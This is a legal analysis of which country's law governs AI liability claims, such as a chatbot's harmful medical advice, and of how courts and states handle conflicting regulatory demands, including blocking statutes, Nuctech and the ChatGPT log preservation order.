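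The developer could still argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is information, which the preamble to the revised directive says is not a product. It could also cite *Krone* (2021), in which a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice and not in the paper. The subscriber could answer that a columnist wrote the horseradish tip, whereas the software composed its own advice, so the defect is in the software. Her argument seems stronger, though the directive's text does not settle the point. If a court rejected it, she would have to prove that the developer was at fault, and Rome II's general rule would apply instead of the one for products.

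### How the facts lead to French law

The general rule, in Article 4, applies the law of the country where the direct injury happens, wherever the developer made its mistake. The place of the damage is the connecting factor, the fact that ties a claim to a country. However, if both sides live in the same country, that country's law applies, and if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country, the court applies the law of that other country. The subscriber was injured in Lyon, so under the general rule French law applies. Henckel observes that the rule suits AI well because a court does not need to work out where the model is located.

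Financial harm is harder to locate. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-77/24* (2026), a dispute over online gambling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an Austrian player's losses occurred in Austria, although the gambling company was Maltese. The Court reasoned that Austrian law protected him by forbidding unlicensed gambling, that he had played from Austria, and that an online game has no obvious location. Someone who lost savings on a chatbot's investment tips could use much of this reasoning. The analogy is weaker where no law in the user's country prohibited the service, because the Court relied partly on the Austrian ban.

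For products, Article 5 replaces the general rule with a sequence. Unless both sides live in the same country, the court takes the first of these laws that fits:

1. the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was on the market there;
2. the law of the country where the buyer acquired the product, if it was on the market there;
3. the law of the country where the damage occurred, if the product was on the market there.

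If a company could not reasonably have foreseen that the product, or one of the same type, would be sold in the country concerned, the law of the company's own country applies instead. Article 5 also makes an exception for cases that are manifestly more closely connected with another country.

The two articles can give different results when users travel. If the subscriber had taken the tablets on holiday in Tokyo, Japanese law would have applied under Article 4, but French law would still have applied under Article 5.

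A chatbot sold worldwide easily fits the sequence. Poesen argues that a company markets a product in a country by putting it into commerce there, even without advertising it. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes the known problems with Article 5 as marginal and largely academic. One is whether the product marketed in the victim's home country must be the same item that caused the harm or only the same type of product. This could matter more for AI if developers sell different versions in different countries.

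In France, an older treaty can displace Article 5 of Rome II, because Rome II does not override earlier treaties that include both a member state and countries outside the EU. One such treaty is the Hague Conference on Private International Law's (HCCH) *Convention of 2 October 1973 on the Law Applicable to Products Liability* (1973). France has been a party since 1977, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the law applicable to products liability*.

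The treaty does not apply between a victim and the company that gave the victim the right to use the product. Our subscriber signed up on the developer's website, so Article 5 governs her claim. If she had used a French company's app that ran on the model and sued the California developer, the court would have applied the treaty. It would still have reached French law, because she lives in the country where the injury happened. The 1973 text doesn't mention software, but Henckel thinks covering AI would fit its spirit.

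The developer's terms of service probably say that California law governs all disputes, but that clause has no effect on this claim. Under Article 14 of Rome II, the parties can choose the law for a non-contractual claim in advance only if all of them are acting commercially and have freely negotiated the choice. A consumer can agree to such a choice only after the harm. The clause is more likely to bind a business customer, though the customer could dispute that it freely negotiated terms it accepted with a click. In a contract claim, Article 6 of Rome I would preserve the protection that French law gives consumers.

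### The AI Act in a French lawsuit

French law now determines who is liable, for what harm and for how much. The subscriber may want to rely on the AI Act as well, but it gives her no right to sue. As EAPIL's *The EU AI Act and Private International Law* explains, the act lets people complain to a supervisory authority and provides no basis for going to court. (EAPIL is the European Association of Private International Law.)

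She may be able to use the act indirectly. Under the revised directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm the victim suffered. Without that presumption, she has to prove that the chatbot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

The act's duties for general-purpose models probably do not trigger the presumption. According to Kaminski and Selbst (2026), legislators built the act on Europe's product safety regime and later added rules for general-purpose models that depart from that framework. The duty to summarize training data does not protect users from kidney injury. The duty to assess systemic risks is more relevant, but it concerns harm across the whole Union, so it does not fit a case about one wrong answer on ibuprofen well. The act's rules for high-risk systems would be more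 useful to claimants, but the EU has postponed them, and they do not cover an ordinary chatbot.

Poesen concludes that the AI Act and the revised directive mostly apply to the same companies abroad. A developer that places a system on the EU market is subject to the act. It is also marketing a product in a member state, so Article 5 leads to that state's law and therefore to the directive.

Article 5 fits less well when a system sends only its results to Europe. Suppose a hospital in Lyon has a firm in Ohio read its scans, and the firm uses an AI tool whose maker sells only in the United States. The tool misses a tumour. The AI Act covers the maker because the hospital uses the tool's output in the Union. But the tool was never on the French market, so none of the three steps in Article 5 determines which law applies. The European Commission lists what happens then among the academic debates.

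A French court would apply the Hague treaty, because the maker supplied nothing to the patient. French law would govern unless the maker showed that it could not reasonably have foreseen its products reaching France through commercial channels, in which case the law of its home state would apply. Even under French law, the directive might not cover a tool that nobody had placed on the EU market. The maker could therefore have duties to European regulators without being strictly liable to the patient under the directive.

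The directive covers software of every risk level, including systems on which the AI Act imposes no duties. But it provides compensation only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a job applicant whom a high-risk system wrongly rejected cannot claim compensation under it.

### Rules that override the choice

Both Rome regulations let a court depart from the governing law to apply overriding mandatory provisions. Article 9 of Rome I defines these as rules that a country regards as so crucial for safeguarding its public interests that they apply whatever law governs the contract. The same definition applies to Article 16 of Rome II. The Lyon court does not need these provisions because French law already governs the subscriber's claim. They matter when the ordinary rules lead to foreign law, which often happens in contracts between companies.

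Suppose a French software company builds a product on the California developer's model under a contract governed by California law. The AI Act requires the developer to give such companies technical information, but the contract doesn't, and the developer refuses. A French court would have to decide whether the AI Act's duty overrides California law.

Melcher (2020), in *Substantive EU Regulations as Overriding Mandatory Rules?*, argues that courts should assess each rule in a regulation separately, not the regulation as a whole. To qualify as an overriding mandatory rule, a rule must affect private relations, be intended to apply internationally, and serve a public interest. Melcher thinks the right to compensation in the EU's data protection law would probably qualify, because data protection is a fundamental right and the law covers companies outside the EU. Compensation for cancelled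 flights is more doubtful. Under this test, the EU AI Act's duty to inform downstream companies has a fair chance of qualifying, because it binds developers wherever they are established and helps companies that build on a model meet their own obligations under the act.

The Court of Justice has since made it harder for courts to override the law that would otherwise apply. In 2014 a Bulgarian woman died in a car accident in Germany. According to the blog Conflict of Laws, German law governed her relatives' claim and compensated mental suffering only if it had caused pathological harm. The German insurer offered €5,000. Bulgarian law could have given them around €60,000, so the relatives asked a Bulgarian court to apply it as an overriding provision.

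EAPIL's *CJEU Adds Requirements for Application of Overriding Mandatory Provisions* (2024) summarises the three conditions the Court set. The case must have close enough links with the court's own country. The rule must protect a public interest, though it may do so by protecting a group of individuals. And the court must first check whether the governing law already achieves the rule's purpose. In a comment on that summary, the lawyer Adrian Briggs calls the conditions face-saving, because a local court can declare them all satisfied and then do what it already intended to do. Gilles Cuniberti replies that they could still constrain courts in other kinds of case. They would hardly constrain the French court here, since California has no comparable duty to inform downstream companies.

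The French company could also avoid these conditions. Both Rome regulations give way to special EU rules on which law applies. Svantesson, in *AI and Private International Law*, regards Article 2 of the AI Act, which sets the act's territorial scope, as such a rule, though it isn't labelled as one. Henckel agrees that Article 2 decides when the act's duties apply, but adds that Rome II still determines which country's liability law supplies the remedy. For claimants, the lack of a right to sue is therefore a bigger obstacle than whether a duty counts as overriding. All this holds only in European courts, and a court in California has no reason to treat the AI Act as overriding the law it would otherwise apply.

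European courts are more cautious about the overriding rules of other countries. Article 16 of Rome II covers only the rules of the court's own country. The Commission had proposed to include foreign rules in limited circumstances, but legislators deleted the proposal. Rome I goes slightly further and says a court may give effect to the overriding rules of the country where the parties must perform the contract, if those rules make performance unlawful.

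The leading case concerns Grigorios Nikiforidis, a teacher at a Greek state school in Nuremberg whose contract was under German law. Greece cut his pay under laws it had passed to reduce its deficit. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) held that a German court could not apply the Greek laws as law, because Greece was neither the country of the court nor the country where he worked. The German court could take them into account as a fact if German law made that fact relevant. According to Conflict of Laws' *Pay Day* (2017), the Federal Labour Court then decided that German law did not, since an employee need not accept a permanent pay cut merely because the employer is short of money. Lehmann and Ungerer (2018), in *Applying or Taking Account of Foreign Overriding Mandatory Provisions*, call the distinction between law and fact "sophism".

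A foreign order that a court cannot apply as law can still affect whether a party owes damages. Suppose an American export order, like the one of June 2026, forces a developer to cut off a French customer whose contract is under French law. If the contract is to be performed in France, a French court cannot apply the American order as law. But French contract law excuses a party when an unforeseeable event beyond its control prevents it from performing, and a government order can be such an event. The developer might then owe no damages.

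### Collecting the money

If the subscriber wins in Lyon, she can seize whatever the developer owns in Europe. The revised directive also lets someone harmed by a product from outside the EU sue its importer or authorised representative in the Union, which may give her a defendant who is easier to reach.

Otherwise she has to ask a California court to recognise her judgment. The state's statute on foreign money judgments favours recognition, but the court can refuse if the French court lacked jurisdiction by American standards or if the judgment offends public policy. A developer that sold subscriptions in France would struggle to dispute jurisdiction. It would have a better case if the French court had based jurisdiction only on the claimant's nationality.

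According to Svantesson, states claim jurisdiction far more readily than they enforce one another's judgments. Judgments for medical costs are among the easier ones to enforce abroad. If the chatbot had defamed the subscriber, a 2010 federal statute would have barred American courts from enforcing a French judgment that fell short of American free-speech standards.

### The same suit in California

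The subscriber could avoid this step by suing in California from the start, if the terms of service don't force her into arbitration and the judge doesn't send the case to France as the more convenient place. The judge might still apply French law. American states use several methods for choosing which law applies, and the result can vary with the legal issue. Suppose that California requires her to prove negligence and France does not. The judge could apply one place's law to that issue and the other's to punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are allowed in California but not under French law.

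| Method | Liability without fault | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Rome II, Article 5 (in a French court) | French law | French law |
| Most significant relationship | Probably French law | Possibly California law |
| Currie's interest analysis | California law | California law |
| Comparative impairment | Probably French law | Probably California law |

Many states use the most-significant-relationship test from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary published in 1971. The court considers where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship is centred. It weighs these contacts by their importance to the issue. For personal injury, it applies the law of the place of injury unless another state has a more significant relationship. That favours French law on liability, but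 on punitive damages a judge might give more weight to the place where the developer made its decisions.

On liability, France and California have a true conflict in Currie's sense, because France has an interest in compensating its injured residents and California has an interest in protecting its companies from liability when they are not at fault. Currie argued that a court should then apply its own state's law. A California court would therefore require the subscriber to prove negligence. The main objection is that the outcome depends on where she sues.

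On punitive damages, however, only California appears to have an interest in applying its own rule. It has an interest in deterring its companies from careless conduct. France refuses such damages to protect defendants, and no defendant here is French. The California Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974). It declined to apply Mexico's cap on damages to a Mexican man's death in California because the defendants were Californians, whom Mexico had no interest in protecting.

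When both states have an interest, California courts now use comparative impairment instead of Currie's approach. They apply the law of the state whose policy would suffer more if its law were not applied. In *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976), a Nevada casino had served drinks to a Californian who was already drunk and who then injured someone on the drive home. Only California law made the seller of the drinks liable. The court applied California law, partly because the casino had advertised for customers there.

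The facts of *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006) are closer to those of an online service. Brokers in Georgia had secretly recorded phone calls with clients in California, which Georgia allowed and California forbade. The court held that California's privacy law would be seriously weakened if firms could ignore it from outside the state, while Georgia would lose little if firms warned their California clients. It applied California law to future calls but refused damages for past ones, because the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia law. By the same reasoning, French liability law would probably govern harm to users in France, and California could still apply its own rule to harm in California.

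### Why a regulator's demand is not open to choice of law

Each of these methods selects one law for a private claim and sets the others aside, but none does this for fines or testing orders. Rome II excludes administrative matters, and Melcher points out that purely public rules, such as those on data protection fines, apply within their own scope whatever law governs a private claim.

Foreign courts will not usually collect a regulator's fine. California's statute on foreign judgments excludes taxes, fines and other penalties, in line with the old rule Marshall stated in *The Antelope*. Whether a payment counts as a penalty depends more on its purpose than its name. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a French award of €2 million for copyright infringement was not a penalty under the California statute, although it took the form of a penalty payment, because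 the money went to the copyright owner and did not punish an offence against the public.

Some lawyers call this refusal the public law taboo and want to relax it. They argue that it shelters companies that break rules both countries support. If California and the EU both want developers to report serious incidents, a California court would advance its own state's policy by collecting an EU fine for failing to report one. Courts elsewhere have made exceptions. In *Iran v Barakat* (2007), the English Court of Appeal let Iran claim antiquities under its heritage laws. In *Evans v European Bank* (2004), an Australian court let an American receiver appointed in an FTC case recover the proceeds of a credit card fraud.

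Judge Learned Hand gave the classic reply in *Moore v. Mitchell* (1929), which is that a court that enforces foreign public law will sometimes have to refuse, and in refusing it passes judgment on another government. A California court that collected fines for the AI Office would need a reason not to collect one for China's internet regulator. A court also cannot promise that foreign courts will enforce its own country's fines in return, though governments can arrange this by treaty. EU countries do collect many of one another's fines, but under common legislation from 2005. The English and Australian exceptions are also narrower than they look, since one concerned ownership of property and the other concerned money for fraud victims.

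The reply is convincing for testing orders, because a court would have to supervise a foreign agency's access to a company's model. It is weaker for a fixed fine under a rule that both countries share. But ending the taboo would not resolve a clash between two regulators, because the courts would then enforce both demands and leave the developer worse off.

### Compensation, and foreign standards as evidence

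A judgment for damages rarely creates a direct conflict between national laws. The developer can pay the subscriber in Lyon without breaking any California rule or changing what the chatbot tells anyone else. If courts in several countries each apply their own liability law to their own residents, the developer's burden grows, but insurance can cover much of it. An order to stop giving certain answers would be harder to confine to one country.

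A court in Lyon can treat the developer's compliance with California's rules as evidence, but not as a defence. Article 17 of Rome II requires a court to take account, "as a matter of fact" and where appropriate, of the safety rules in force at the time and place of the event that gave rise to liability. For example, a French court that applies French law to a crash in England would still judge the drivers by the English rule of keeping left.

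For a model, the place of the event can be uncertain. Svantesson imagines an Italian company whose model and data are on servers in the United States and Singapore, while its staff work in India and Nigeria. A court might choose the place where a developer made its main safety decisions, which in the Lyon case would be California. If the Hague treaty applied, the court could consider the safety rules in force where the product came onto the market, which for a worldwide release could equally be France or California.

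SB 53 would not help the developer much under either rule. It sets no standard for ordinary medical answers, so compliance with it shows little about the chatbot's advice on ibuprofen. Under the directive, the subscriber doesn't have to prove fault, so the developer can't defeat her claim just by showing it was careful. If she did have to prove negligence, California's rules might even help her. If the developer had promised tests of medical advice in its published framework and then skipped them, a French judge could treat this as evidence of carelessness.

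## When one state orders what another forbids

Handing a file to one government can break another's law against the transfer, a problem that paying damages does not raise. Courts usually respond by limiting their own state's demand. Governments sometimes respond instead by forbidding companies to comply with a foreign state's demand.

| Tool | Situation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption against extraterritoriality | A statute does not mention conduct abroad | Does the text clearly cover foreign conduct? If not, did the conduct that matters happen at home? | If both answers are no, the statute does not apply |
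| Comity | A court wants something that foreign law protects | How do the court's need and the foreign state's interest compare? | The court keeps, narrows or drops its demand |
| Foreign sovereign compulsion | A company broke one state's law because another state ordered it to | Was the order real, the threatened penalty severe, and the company's effort to avoid the clash sincere? | The court may excuse the company or reduce the penalty |
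| Blocking statute | A foreign state makes a demand that the company's own state has blocked | Does the ban cover the company, and does the company have an exemption? | Without an exemption, the company must refuse |

### How courts limit their own state's demands

American courts first ask whether the statute applies. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York over false figures from its Florida subsidiary. The Supreme Court held that a statute covers conduct abroad only if it clearly provides for it, and the securities statute did not. The Court then decided that the statute is mainly about buying and selling securities. The sales had taken place in Australia, so the investors lost, even though some of the alleged deception had occurred in Florida.

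This presumption will remove few conflicts between AI laws, because the EU and South Korean laws explicitly apply to foreign companies. It could matter for SB 53, which has no such clause, because California courts apply a similar presumption to state statutes. A Paris developer could argue that SB 53 doesn't cover its testing in France. California would probably reply that releasing the model to Californians is conduct in California.

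If the statute does apply, a court may still decline to apply it out of comity. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Society Nat. Ind. Aero. v. U. S. Dist. Court* (1987), usually called *Aérospatiale*. After a French light aircraft crashed in Iowa, the injured people sought design documents from its makers, two companies owned by the French state. A French law made it a crime to hand over such documents for foreign proceedings except through treaty channels. The companies argued that the claimants should at least first try the Hague Evidence Convention, under which a court sends its request to the authorities of the country where the evidence is.

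The Court refused to lay down such a rule and told trial judges to examine each request. It listed five factors:

1. how important the documents are to the case;
2. how specific the request is;
3. whether the information originated in the United States;
4. whether there is another way to get it;
5. whether refusal would harm important American interests more than disclosure would harm those of the foreign state.

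The French law did not take away an American judge's power to order disclosure. It counted only as evidence of which interests France sought to protect and how strong those interests were.

Suppose a federal court wants a developer's safety tests from Beijing. A request for every log since the company's founding would do badly on the second factor, while a request for last March's tests on one type of cyberattack would do much better, especially if the case depended on what the company knew in March.

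Foreign sovereign compulsion becomes relevant once a company has disobeyed an order. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company could not produce all the bank records an American court had ordered, because Swiss secrecy law forbade it. The Supreme Court upheld the order but ruled that the trial court should not have dismissed the company's case, because the company had tried in good faith to comply.

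A foreign order can also excuse the underlying conduct. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing export prices, and the makers answered, with support from China's commerce ministry, that Chinese law required them to. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that judges must give respectful consideration to a foreign government's account of its own law but need not accept it. In 2021 an appeals court examined the Chinese rules itself, found that they did require price-fixing, and threw out a judgment of about $147 million on comity grounds.

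A Chinese developer facing an American claim over censored answers would need similar proof, which could be hard to find because Chinese content rules take shape largely through administrative interpretation. The defence may not exist in a European court. According to Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, neither EU nor Chinese law has an equivalent.

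### The EU Blocking Statute and Bank Melli

The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya that also restricted European companies. An annex lists the foreign laws that people and companies in the EU may not obey. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and a company that suffers losses because of the laws can sue whoever caused them. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with a listed law if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.

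The Court of Justice of the EU's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021) shows what happens to a company subject to conflicting laws. Telekom Deutschland supplied phone and internet lines to the German offices of Bank Melli, a bank owned by the Iranian state. In November 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions that also punished non-Americans for dealing with the bank outside the United States. Eleven days later, Telekom cancelled the bank's contracts with immediate effect. It did the same to at least four other companies with links to Iran. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, while Bank Melli could not do business in Germany without the lines.

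A Hamburg court made Telekom keep the lines open for the normal notice periods. Telekom then gave ordinary notice without stating a reason, and the bank argued that Telekom's only reason was to comply with the sanctions.

The Court of Justice held that the ban applied even though no American authority had ordered Telekom to do anything, because the threat of penalties is enough to make companies comply. The Court also held that a company may end such a contract without giving reasons, but if all the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying the listed law, it has to prove that it had another motive. German law would normally have left the whole burden of proof on the bank, which had no access to Telekom's internal papers.

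If Telekom could not prove another motive, the cancellation was void, unless the effect on Telekom would be disproportionate. The German court had to weigh the aims of the statute against the likelihood and size of Telekom's losses. The Court of Justice also considered it relevant that Telekom had never applied for an exemption. Telekom also risked a fine of up to €500,000 under German law.

That fine is small compared with half of a telecoms group's revenue, and many large European companies left Iran after 2018 despite the statute. In this case, the statute mainly gave the Iranian bank an argument in a contract dispute. The Court's test also makes the statute weaker as American pressure grows, because a company with more to lose in the United States has a better claim that keeping the contract would be disproportionate.

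The statute doesn't currently help with AI rules, because no AI law is in its annex. The Commission can add laws, as it did in 2018 when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, but it has been slow to use this power. Spain asked it to protect companies that deal with the International Criminal Court from American sanctions, and Middle East Eye reported that the Commission had neither acted nor explained the delay.

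### China's blocking rules

China's commerce ministry issued similar rules in January 2021, mainly to counter American sanctions on trade between China and other countries. It first used them on 2 May 2026, to forbid compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of trading with Iran. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order also binds Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies and foreign nationals in China. Violators risk warnings and fines.

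Contract terms may not resolve the conflict. Vinge's *Sanctions update 3/2026* (2026) reports that China's Supreme Court held in June 2026 that the country's main anti-sanctions law applies mandatorily. A Chinese court would therefore probably apply that law even if the contract chose English or New York law.

State Council Decree 835, a newer regulation in force since April 2026, matters more for AI because China has used it against foreign requests for information. The decree lets the justice ministry declare a foreign measure unlawful. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, the ministry considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct has enough connection with the foreign state, and whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of its citizens and companies. It may also consider any other relevant factor, so companies can hardly predict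 the outcome. Once the ministry publishes a declaration, nobody may carry out the measure or help others do so.

Both declarations so far concern the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission investigate companies that may have an unfair advantage from state support. In the second, made in August 2026, China objected to the investigation of the retailer JD.com. Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's complaint that the EU had demanded extensive information from Chinese banks, some of it irrelevant. CMS notes that this declaration restricts only the flow of information out of China, not the investigation itself. But the declaration doesn't specify which information, so a bank or supplier that receives a European questionnaire has to guess which answers it may send.

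### What Nuctech had to prove

The first declaration concerned Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Its case is the closest existing parallel to a demand for AI test records. In April 2024, Commission officials inspected its offices in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for the contents of employees' mailboxes, which were stored on the parent company's servers in China. Nuctech's lawyers at VBB (2026) say that the request covered 21 mailboxes and that exporting them required prior Chinese approval.

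Nuctech asked the EU courts to suspend the Commission's demand for emails, arguing that it faced EU fines if it refused and possible criminal penalties in China if it complied. In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the president of the EU General Court rejected the request. Nuctech had not explained why its European offices could not open the mailboxes from their own laptops. It had not shown that the Chinese criminal provisions covered these emails, that it had asked the Chinese authorities for permission, or that it had proposed another way to supply the information. The president also held that the validity of a Commission decision depends on EU law, not Chinese law.

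Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) notes that this ruling was only interim. At the hearing of the main case in April 2026, Nuctech told the judges that it had handed over data "under duress" and at the risk of breaking China's data security law, according to Crofts's *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid* (2026). The Chinese declaration followed a month later. Had it come in 2024, it would have supplied some of the proof that Nuctech lacked.

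It might not have changed the result. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) describes how the Commission has treated similar refusals in trade cases. When Chinese banks withheld loan records in an investigation of coated paper, the Commission used much higher interest rates from elsewhere as its benchmark and concluded that the paper makers had received cheap state-backed credit. The makers sued and lost. A company that withholds information may therefore receive a less favorable final decision, even if it is never fined for refusing.

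The risk on the Chinese side is harder to measure. China can put foreign companies that help carry out a blocked measure on a "malicious entity list", freeze their assets and restrict their trade and data transfers. Chinese companies that suffer losses can sue these foreign companies. The decree's harshest penalties for disobedience require a formal prohibition order addressed to particular companies, and CMS knew of no such order in August 2026.

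### A foreign regulator asks for test logs

The EU and China also restrict disclosure to foreign authorities under general laws, which apply without any special declaration.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, European authorities may recognise or enforce a foreign judgment or official decision requiring a company to hand over personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. But the article leaves intact the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, including one for transfers necessary for legal claims.

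Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is stricter. It bars anyone in China from giving any data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement authority without official approval. Fines for serious violations can reach 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), and the authorities may also suspend a company's business.

Suppose the company that launched one model in four markets ran its safety tests in San Francisco, Paris and Beijing, and each office kept its own logs of prompts, answers and graders' notes. After a serious incident, a foreign regulator demands the logs.

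| Logs held in | Request from | Main obstacle | Most promising response |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | EU AI Office | Usually none, unless the logs include users' private messages or classified material | Remove those parts and send the rest |
| Paris | California's attorney general | GDPR Article 48 for personal data; the French blocking law for technical documents | Remove personal data and consult the French economy ministry |
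| Beijing | EU AI Office | Article 36 for all data | Ask for Chinese approval and offer to repeat the tests in Europe |

The San Francisco logs are the easiest to hand over. No general American law stops a company from giving its own test results to a foreign regulator, although a 1986 statute restricts online services from disclosing their users' communications.

Article 48 applies to the Paris logs only to the extent that they contain personal data, such as testers' names or prompts from real users. The company can usually remove this data without making the results less informative. The legal assistance treaty between the EU and the United States would not apply to an investigation under SB 53, because the treaty covers criminal matters and the investigation would be civil.

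The French law at issue in *Aérospatiale* is a bigger problem, because it protects technical documents whether or not they contain personal data. The maximum penalty for an individual is six months in prison and an €18,000 fine. French courts have hardly ever imposed it, and the best-known conviction ended in a €10,000 fine for a lawyer. This record weakens the law in American courts, because *Aérospatiale* lets a judge infer how much a state cares about a blocking law from how the state enforces it.

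Removing names does not help with the Beijing logs, because Article 36 covers the test results too. The law does not define "law enforcement authority", so the company could argue that the AI Office isn't one. Relying on that argument would be unwise, since Nuctech cited the same article against another department of the Commission. If the company refuses the AI Office's order, the AI Office can impose a far larger fine than the Chinese one. But a Chinese developer that loses its Chinese business licence could go out of business, so the fines alone don't determine which order it will obey.

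An AI developer has an option that Nuctech did not. Nobody can recreate an old email, but a model's weights are the same everywhere, so the AI Office can use its own evaluation powers to rerun the tests in Europe. By offering to help, the developer would address the court's complaint that Nuctech had suggested no alternative. The offer would also count under the fourth *Aérospatiale* factor if the request came from an American court. But new tests show what the model does, not what the developer knew before release, so the AI Office needs the original logs if it suspects that the company ignored a warning.

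The developer could reduce the problem by storing a copy of each log outside China from the start, if Chinese data export rules allow it. Article 36 applies to data stored in China, so it should not cover a copy in Paris. Some companies may not want such a copy, because it would leave them fewer excuses for withholding logs in Europe.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, an American magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user or a privacy law called for deletion. *The New York Times* and other publishers had sued the company for copyright infringement, and they feared that users who got around a paywall with ChatGPT would delete the evidence.

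OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the May order required it to keep those of free users and most paying individuals. The order did not apply to customers of its enterprise and education services, and it had no exception for Europeans. OpenAI told users that it would comply while it challenged the order, and that it would store the data separately and let only a small legal and security team access it. A district judge upheld the order in June.

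For most European conversations, the order probably conflicted directly with the GDPR, which gives people a right to have their data erased. The GDPR makes an exception for legal obligations, but only those under EU or member state law, so an American order does not qualify. Another exception allows a company to keep data that is necessary for legal claims, and does not require those claims to be European. OpenAI could have relied on this for conversations that reproduced newspaper articles, but it is much harder to see why a copyright case about American newspapers required keeping a deleted chat in Polish about someone's divorce.

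Article 48 of the GDPR was less relevant at this stage, because the order required OpenAI to store data and not to disclose it.

At a hearing in January, the judge had asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats of users who wanted them deleted. OpenAI objected to preserving everything, but the judge was not satisfied that it had offered a workable alternative. A proposal to exclude European accounts, or to keep only chats that matched the publishers' articles, might have narrowed the order from the start.

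On 9 October 2025 the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty, as of 26 September, to keep new data, except for certain accounts that the publishers had identified. OpenAI went back to its normal deletion schedule, but the existing archive remained, so the problem continued for any European whose deleted chats were still in it. Because of the agreement, no court had to decide whether the American duty or the European one should prevail.

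### Copyright rules for training done elsewhere

States can also influence conduct abroad by setting conditions for selling at home. EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out in machine-readable form. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including these opt-outs. Recital 106, a paragraph in the act's preamble, says this duty applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model.

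Suppose a developer in Virginia trains a model on an American copy of a French newspaper's archive, although the newspaper has opted out. American law may well permit this as fair use. The developer then sells the model in France.

The main argument for recital 106 is fair competition. Without the recital, a company could gain an advantage in Europe by training where copyright is weaker. Supporters treat it as a condition of entering the market, like any other product rule. The EU already makes similar demands about how goods are made, for example by banning the sale of beef and soy from recently deforested land. *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence* (Milejska, 2026) likewise describes the copyright policy as a public-law requirement for market access, separate from private claims for infringement.

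Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* presents two objections. First, the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital can explain a binding article but cannot create a duty. The deforestation rule, by contrast, is in the binding text. Second, copyright is territorial. Under Article 8 of Rome II, a court applies the law of the country for which the owner claims protection, and French copyright law does not govern copying in Virginia. A developer that ignored the opt-out there has therefore complied with all the EU copyright law that applied to it, and it would be odd to fine the company for lacking a policy to follow rules that did not bind it.

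Some scholars propose a middle position. Peukert would apply the duty when the developer collected material from servers in the EU, which would cover a developer that copied the newspaper's own website from a server in Paris. Rosati would go further and apply EU law to copying anywhere if the copying was essential to a model on sale in Europe. The objection to Rosati's view is that EU law treats copying for training and the later sale of the model as separate acts.

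The objections seem stronger on the present text, though they would be much weaker if legislators moved the rule into an article. Courts may also make the question less important. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. If that view prevails, selling such a model in Europe could involve copying there, wherever the model was trained. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about an image model in the same month.

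The Code of Practice achieves much of the recital's aim through voluntary commitments. Developers that sign its copyright chapter promise to respect opt-outs when they collect data from the web, and the promise is not limited to Europe. Because American law permits training on such material but does not require it, a developer can keep the promise without breaking American law. The burden falls partly on American users, who get a model trained on less data because of a European rule.

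### Who decides, and when

Four of the nine justices in *Aérospatiale* wanted courts to try the Hague convention first in most cases. Justice Blackmun wrote for them that judges are badly placed to weigh foreign interests, and that the executive normally decides whether a matter is worth offending another country. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* concludes that all of Blackmun's warnings about how American judges would handle these disputes have come true, and that the convention is now practically irrelevant in American courts.

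The vitamin C case partly answers Blackmun, because an American court deferred to China in a large dispute. But the buyers sued in 2005, so the makers waited sixteen years for that result. Nuctech was still waiting for a judgment more than two years after the inspection, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*. A developer may release several models in that time, and it needs to know before each release which records it can hand over.

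China's procedure is faster, but an executive ministry assesses the foreign government's demand partly by its effect on China's interests. European and American judges are more independent, but they also apply their own jurisdiction's law and cannot bind the regulator in the other jurisdiction. If a French court excused a developer from sending its Paris logs to California, California's attorney general could still seek penalties under SB 53.

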